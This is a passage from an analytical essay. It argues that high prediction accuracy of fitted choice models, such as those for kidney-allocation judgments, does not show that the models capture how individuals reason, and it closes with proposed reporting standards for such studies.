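The two most accurate models, the two-stage model and logistic regression, describe P4 quite differently. The tree is 8 points less accurate than the two-stage model, yet it shares two of the nonlinear patterns that logistic regression lacks. Similar accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether two models describe a person in the same way. Based on their error rates alone, the two-stage model and logistic regression could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 46% of P4's held-out answers.

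Cousins and colleagues say that the simpler models uncovered only some of the nuances in P4's decisions. This assumes that the two-stage account is correct, but nobody knows P4's actual rule. The tree reached the same patterns by a different procedure, which gives the two-stage account some support. But both models were fitted to the same few hundred answers, so both could have fitted the same chance pattern.

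A more direct test would be to ask P4 about pairs for which the accounts predict different choices. For example, both patients might drink the same amount and have the same number of dependents (at least one), while one would gain more years of life. If life gained matters only for patients without dependents, P4 should have no systematic preference. If P4 adds up fixed weights, P4 should usually choose the patient who would gain more. Only about 5% of random pairs in Study One have this form, or about six of the 115 held-out answers, so they barely affect overall accuracy.

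Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend this kind of test. They argue for AI systems that reason as their users would with enough time and information. They suggest changing the features a person calls important to see whether the person's choices change accordingly. They also suggest recording which information people look at first, tracking their eye movements, or asking them to think aloud. None of these methods is conclusive, but agreement between several would be better evidence of how someone reasons than a one-point gain in accuracy.

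### Why weighted sums predict people who don't add

Linear models can predict the judgments of people who don't reason linearly. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) explains that a weighted sum works well when each feature pushes the judgment in the same direction, whatever the other features are. For instance, having more dependents might always help a patient's case, even if it helps some patients much more than others. The exact weights matter little, so a model with equal weights can often do well.

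Suppose someone scores each patient by multiplying the decades of life gained by the number of people who depend on the patient's survival, including the patient. In the table, the first number in each cell is this person's score, and the number in brackets is the score from a linear model that adds the two numbers instead.

| | 1 decade gained | 2 decades gained | 3 decades gained |
|---|---|---|---|
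| No dependents | 1 (2) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| 1 dependent | 2 (3) | 4 (4) | 6 (5) |
| 2 dependents | 3 (4) | 6 (5) | 9 (6) |

Whenever the linear model scores one patient higher than another, so does the person. The model fails only when it ties a patient the person scores 4 with one the person scores 3, which happens in 4 of the 81 ordered pairs. If the model guesses on those 4 and we leave out the pairs the person also ties, its accuracy is 97%.

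Yet the linear model misdescribes the person's reasoning. In the model, an extra dependent counts as much as an extra decade of life for every patient. For the person, an extra dependent adds one point if the patient would gain one decade and three points if the patient would gain three decades.

Even perfect accuracy would not show how a person reasons. Suppose someone chooses between patients by multiplying the numbers that describe each one. A two-stage model that takes the logarithm of each number and adds the results would predict every choice correctly, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and ranks the patients in the same order. No comparison between patients could reveal that the person multiplies while the model adds.

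A model that predicts well can also have the wrong weights. If a person scores patients by adding up four features with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a model with four equal weights would still choose the same patient in about 87% of random pairs. This assumes that the features vary independently by similar amounts and that the score differences are roughly normal. Anyone who read the equal weights as the person's moral priorities would wrongly conclude that the fourth feature matters as much to that person as the first.

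### When the right answer is enough

One reply is that how a model reasons doesn't matter if its predictions are good. *Position* quotes the view that trust in AI should rest primarily on objective performance, and agrees that people may not care how a system reasons when it forecasts the weather or debugs code. It also grants that a large difference in accuracy could be reason enough to choose a system that reasons differently from its user.

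Their disagreement concerns high-stakes decisions by systems of similar accuracy. They surveyed 150 people in the US about three imaginary kinds of AI, which they described as equally accurate. One could not explain its decisions. Another explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The third explained them accurately and reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting.

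The survey is evidence that people want AI to reason like a human in some moral settings, but not that they specifically want it to model their own reasoning. The system they preferred imitated "a thoughtful, informed person", who might not share their priorities. It was also described more attractively than the alternative, whose reasoning could feel "foreign". In separate questions about driverless cars and kidney allocation, most participants considered accuracy essential. More than a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide much as they would if they had enough time and information, and another quarter considered this very desirable.

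In interviews about kidney allocation, one participant, P8, worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. A high accuracy figure could ease the worry about wrong decisions, but it wouldn't show that a model reaches its decisions the way P8 does. A model with the wrong priorities can agree with P8 on most cases and then fail on one that matters. Others feared that a machine would lack empathy or stop valuing a person's life. Of the 20 interviewees, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, while 17 advised caution and substantial human oversight.

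Keswani and colleagues report that a few interviewees thought they were biased towards certain features, for example favoring dependents because they were parents themselves, and hoped that AI would be more objective. A model that predicted these people perfectly would reproduce the bias they wanted to avoid.

An experiment with AI advisors separates decisions from reasons more directly, although it did not use fitted choice models. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three advisors' replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons, and the third used the person's values to argue for the opposite decision.

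| | Decision and reasons match | Only the decision matches | Only the reasons match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as the advisor to ask | 31% | 29% | 40% |

The third advisor came first, though it should have come last if people cared only about agreement on the decision. This may be because people asking for advice want to hear a good argument for the alternative. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some of the "opposite" recommendations may have been what the participant would have chosen.

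Participants' preference for advisors that matched their reasons weakened when they considered using the advisors for new tasks. The advisor that matched only their reasons lost 12.9 percentage points of support relative to the one that matched both their reasons and their decisions, and no advisor was consistently preferred. Participants refused all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them. An advisor's agreement with a person's decisions, reasons or both therefore doesn't give it permission to decide for that person.

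People may also reject a system because of the reasons it uses, even if its decisions usually match their own. *Position* describes military medics who would let a colleague with a different tolerance for personal risk make triage decisions for them. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions often refused to delegate to a colleague who favoured patients from their own group. Many people might reject a kidney model that relied on ethnicity for the same reason, even if ethnicity made it more accurate.

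### New features, extreme values and rare cases

Cousins and colleagues divided each person's answers at random, so their test pairs had the same features, the same range of values and roughly the same mixture of easy and hard cases as the training pairs. Their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the models would predict choices in cases that differ in any of these ways.

Adding a feature to a model can change the weights that its existing features should have. One interviewee, P3, gave weight to waiting time but said that a patient with one year left to live should come before somebody who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less. The kidney surveys did not include urgency, so a model fitted to them would make the same prediction whether the patient had one year left or ten. Adding a weight for urgency might also require reducing the weight on waiting time, because many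 interviewees used waiting time as a sign of urgency and might care less about it once they could see urgency directly.

Extreme values reveal errors that are hidden in the original range. The linear model in the earlier example gives a patient 0.8 points per dependent and 1 point per decade of life gained, to approximate the choices of a person who cares only whether the patient has any dependents. It was nearly as accurate as the person's true rule when patients had at most two dependents and gained at most three decades. Now suppose patient A has five dependents and would gain one decade, while patient B has none and would gain four.

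| | A's points for dependents | B's extra points for life gained | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 1.5 | 3 | 18% |
| The linear model | 4 | 3 | 73% |

The model predicts the wrong patient with high confidence. A two-stage model would avoid this mistake only if the researcher made a good assumption about values that were missing from the data used to fit it. Requiring that scores never fall as the number of dependents rises ensures that five dependents count at least as much as two, but it doesn't determine how much more.

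A model can also have high overall accuracy while getting rare cases wrong, because they hardly affect the average. If 1% of cases involve some grave consideration and the model gets every one of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. A test set of 115 answers would contain about one such case. Even if it contained five and the model got all five right, the model's true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). To find out how a model handles grave cases, researchers have to deliberately include many of them and report those results separately.

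Applying a model to another kind of decision is harder still. *Position* notes that models of human reasoning in one domain often fail in others because they depend heavily on how researchers frame the task and represent its features. The weights a person gives to dependents and drinking in a kidney survey have no obvious counterparts in a dilemma about a driverless car. Even if separate models predicted the person's choices well in both cases, that accuracy would not show that the person applies the same moral principle to each.

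Researchers could run part of a stricter test on data they already have. They could train a model on pairs in which no patient has two dependents, then test it on pairs in which at least one does, instead of holding out random answers. They could also train on pairs with small differences and test on pairs with large ones. A fall in accuracy compared with a random split of the same size would show how much the model depends on familiar cases. Even a model that did well might fail on cases involving a feature that the survey left out.

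### A choice is not always a considered view

In one of the kidney interviews, P14 had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would gain ten years and a patient without one who would gain twenty. P14 chose the first, reasoning that ten more years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A model could predict that choice correctly, but someone who took the prediction as a firm moral verdict would misjudge how sure P14 was.

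Other interviewees changed their minds while explaining themselves. P13 said that weekly work hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. P8 and P11 changed their opinions on whether dependents were important when asked for their reasons. In all, 4 of the 20 changed an opinion, and 6 expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, some adding that more information about the patients might change their decision. A model that accurately predicts their quick survey answers might therefore fail to predict the answers they would give after some thought.

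A forced choice does not record whether a person was conflicted or indifferent, two states that Flanigan and Si distinguish. A person may be conflicted about whether to save their mother or a thousand strangers, but indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. The Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between the evidence for each option, so it cannot distinguish the two states.

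| | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Difference | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons on both sides | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 73% |
| A weak reason on one side | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 73% |

The probabilities use the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations. The two situations are morally very different, but the standard model treats them identically. It could be perfectly calibrated for both without showing that one of them would trouble the person deeply. Reports of indecision would help distinguish the two situations and also reduce the number of questions needed.

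People may also reject a pattern in their own choices. *Position* gives the example of a hiring manager who says educational diversity is important but whose choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. A model fitted to those choices would predict them accurately by reproducing a preference the manager might reject.

The manager's statement may still not be the true preference, since people sometimes misdescribe their reasoning or say what they think others want to hear. *Position* suggests showing people the conflict and asking whether they want to change the model or their decision. Accuracy on the old choices could fall after such a conversation even though the model better represented what the person endorses.

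### Priorities that single comparisons miss

Some moral views concern a policy as a whole. A person may want every group to receive its fair share of kidneys over time without having a view on who should get any particular kidney. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, because how they apply to one case depends on what the policy does in others. Their examples are proportionality between groups, egalitarianism (nobody should receive too little in the long run) and equal treatment of people who differ only in a protected characteristic.

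Their model describes how somebody with such priorities might answer a single comparison:

1. Each priority assigns a value to every complete policy, and has a weight that reflects its importance to the person.
2. For each way the policy could handle all other cases, the person considers how much the priority would gain if A were chosen over B in this one.
3. The person combines these gains into one number for each priority, for example by taking their average.
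4. The person multiplies each number by the priority's weight and adds up the evidence for A and for B.

Suppose a policy distributes two identical goods, one at a time, between the person's relative and a stranger. The person gives a weight of 0.9 to equality and 0.1 to helping family. Equality has a value of 1 if each recipient gets one good and 0 if either gets both. The researcher asks only who should get the first good.

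| Who gets the second good | Equality if the relative gets the first | Equality if the stranger gets the first | Gain from choosing the relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relative | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The stranger | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The average gain is zero, so equality doesn't affect the answer. Helping family always favours the relative, so the person chooses the relative. The same reasoning applies to the second good. If the person answers without noise, a model that always predicts the relative is 100% accurate.

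Used as a policy, that model gives both goods to the relative. Here is how the person would value each policy, if the family priority is worth 1 when the relative gets both goods and 0.5 when the relative gets one:

| Policy | Equality (weight 0.9) | Family (weight 0.1) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

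The perfectly accurate model recommends a policy that the person considers almost as bad as the worst one available. Flanigan and Si prove that when the gains cancel exactly, as they do here, no method can recover the priority's weight from single comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Proportionality can mislead a model in another way. Suppose the two recipients stand for two groups, and the person thinks the first should get 55% of the goods and the second 45%. If we measure disproportion by the squared gaps between actual and target shares, giving one good to the first group reduces disproportion by 0.60 when the other good goes to the second group, and increases it by 0.40 when the other good also goes to the first. On average, disproportion falls by 0.10, so the person leans towards the first group in both comparisons. A standard model fitted to these choices would give the first group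 everything, although the person would much rather give one good to each.

These results depend on the assumption that people consider all the other cases evenly when they answer. A real participant who has just favoured the relative might favour the stranger next time to balance things out. Under a standard model, this would count as inconsistency, and Flanigan and Si suggest that such priorities may explain some of the inconsistency in real surveys. Their proofs don't show how many people have these priorities, but some kidney interviewees worried that counting dependents would be unfair to people without children, which could be a concern about the overall pattern of allocation.

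A mild preference can produce a similar problem even without such priorities. If someone chooses the parent in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, a model is most accurate when it predicts the parent every time. A hospital that followed those predictions would never give a kidney to the childless patient in these pairs, although the person would have done so in 40% of them.

Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities for the whole policy, then using the answers to interpret their comparisons, but leave the details to future work. A simpler precaution would be to show people the overall results of a fitted model, such as the share of kidneys that would go to each group, before treating its predictions as their policy.

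### What studies should report

An average accuracy figure is much easier to interpret if the study explains how it chose the test pairs and also reports the following:

1. The accuracy of simple baselines on the same held-out answers, including the best one-feature rule and a single model fitted to everybody.
2. An estimate of the accuracy ceiling, based on repeating a random sample of the test pairs rather than only the easiest or most controversial ones.
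3. Accuracy by score difference, with separate figures for close calls and easy pairs. When comparing models, researchers should use one model's scores to sort the pairs for all of them, so that every model faces the same close calls.
4. Calibration, meaning how often people chose an option when the model gave it a probability of, say, 70% to 80%. Pooling people makes the estimate more precise, but the study should also check whether the model is overconfident about some of them and underconfident about others.
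5. Disagreement between models of similar accuracy, both on the held-out answers and on all possible pairs. Study One has few enough possible comparisons for a researcher to find every disagreement without asking another question, then put some of those pairs to the person.
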